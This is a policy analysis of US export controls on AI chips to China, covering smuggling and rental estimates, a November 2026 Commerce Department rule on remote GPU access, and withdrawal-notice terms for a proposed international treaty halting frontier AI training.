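American export controls on China are the largest test so far of whether denying chips to a country works. Chinese companies legally owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. China has also struggled to make replacements. An analysis by Feith for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

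Smuggling makes up for part of the loss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reached its median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by combining two estimates. The first, about 530,000, used indictments and press investigations to count chips diverted from legal supply chains, then added an allowance for undetected cases. The second, about 700,000, multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both depend heavily on guesses about how much smuggling goes unseen. The public allegations alone add up to almost 300,000.

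The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute, which would bring China's share to roughly 8%. That is low for a country with about a sixth of the world economy, but American controls did not cause all of the shortfall, because Beijing also restricted imports of some Nvidia chips. Denying China chips has limited its models much less than its hardware. In December 2026, the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind the public frontier.

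Some of the smuggling should have been easy to notice. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Comparing orders with the buyer's power supply would catch cases like this. Small shipments are harder to stop. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to find 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth only about $13 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to China or Hong Kong.

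Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, which was generally legal. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia checked in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips had entered mainland China under the licences available since December 2025. Smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the AI compute available to Chinese companies.

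The US Commerce Department's rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to restrict the rental of computing power abroad. The department's export control bureau said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers chips that a data centre later switches to such customers. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, unless the customer is American.

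The rule counts computing power as significant above a total of 12 million on the government's performance scale, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 each. That many chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but only about 38 days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. The rule could therefore do a lot to keep outsiders from the frontier and still fall far short of enforcing the draft. The rule is too new to know how well it works. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

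Denying chips to outsiders would probably work better under a US-China agreement. Selling smuggled American chips is legal in China today. A Chinese government that had joined a halt would have reason to ban these sales and to help stop chips from reaching other countries. Few outsiders could match China's network of dealers, but one that smuggled in a tenth as many chips as China would have about 66,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks.

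### Leaving when an outsider catches up

If denial fails, the parties may want to leave the agreement before the outsider overtakes them. For this case, Finke proposes four months' notice, which matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. This is cautious, since the fastest plan Finke found for a gigawatt-scale site would take a year. Most of the 86 international agreements in a 2010 survey by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau require longer notice.

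Suppose an outsider starts to build in January and finishes at the end of April. If its training run takes a month, it will have a model at the treaty's limit by the end of May. A party that detected the construction and gave notice at the end of January could resume training at the end of May, with its own data centres ready. Under the twelve months' notice in the MIRI draft, it would have to wait until the following January, and by then the outsider could have trained several more models.

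But the four months in which a party waits to leave are also the coalition's best chance to stop the construction, and parties preparing to race may not try very hard to stop it. The treaty could reconcile the two proposals by requiring twelve months' notice in general, and four only when its inspectors confirm that a non-party is building a large enough data centre. A government could not then use a rumour as an excuse to leave early. If a party suspends its notice and later resumes it, the notice period should start again from the beginning, so that no party could leave with a day's warning as North Korea did.

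Finke's recommendation assumes that the parties cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth, and that frontier data centres will not become faster to build. If no non-party could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. The parties can safely require longer notice of withdrawal from each other as they get better at tracking chips and denying them to outsiders.
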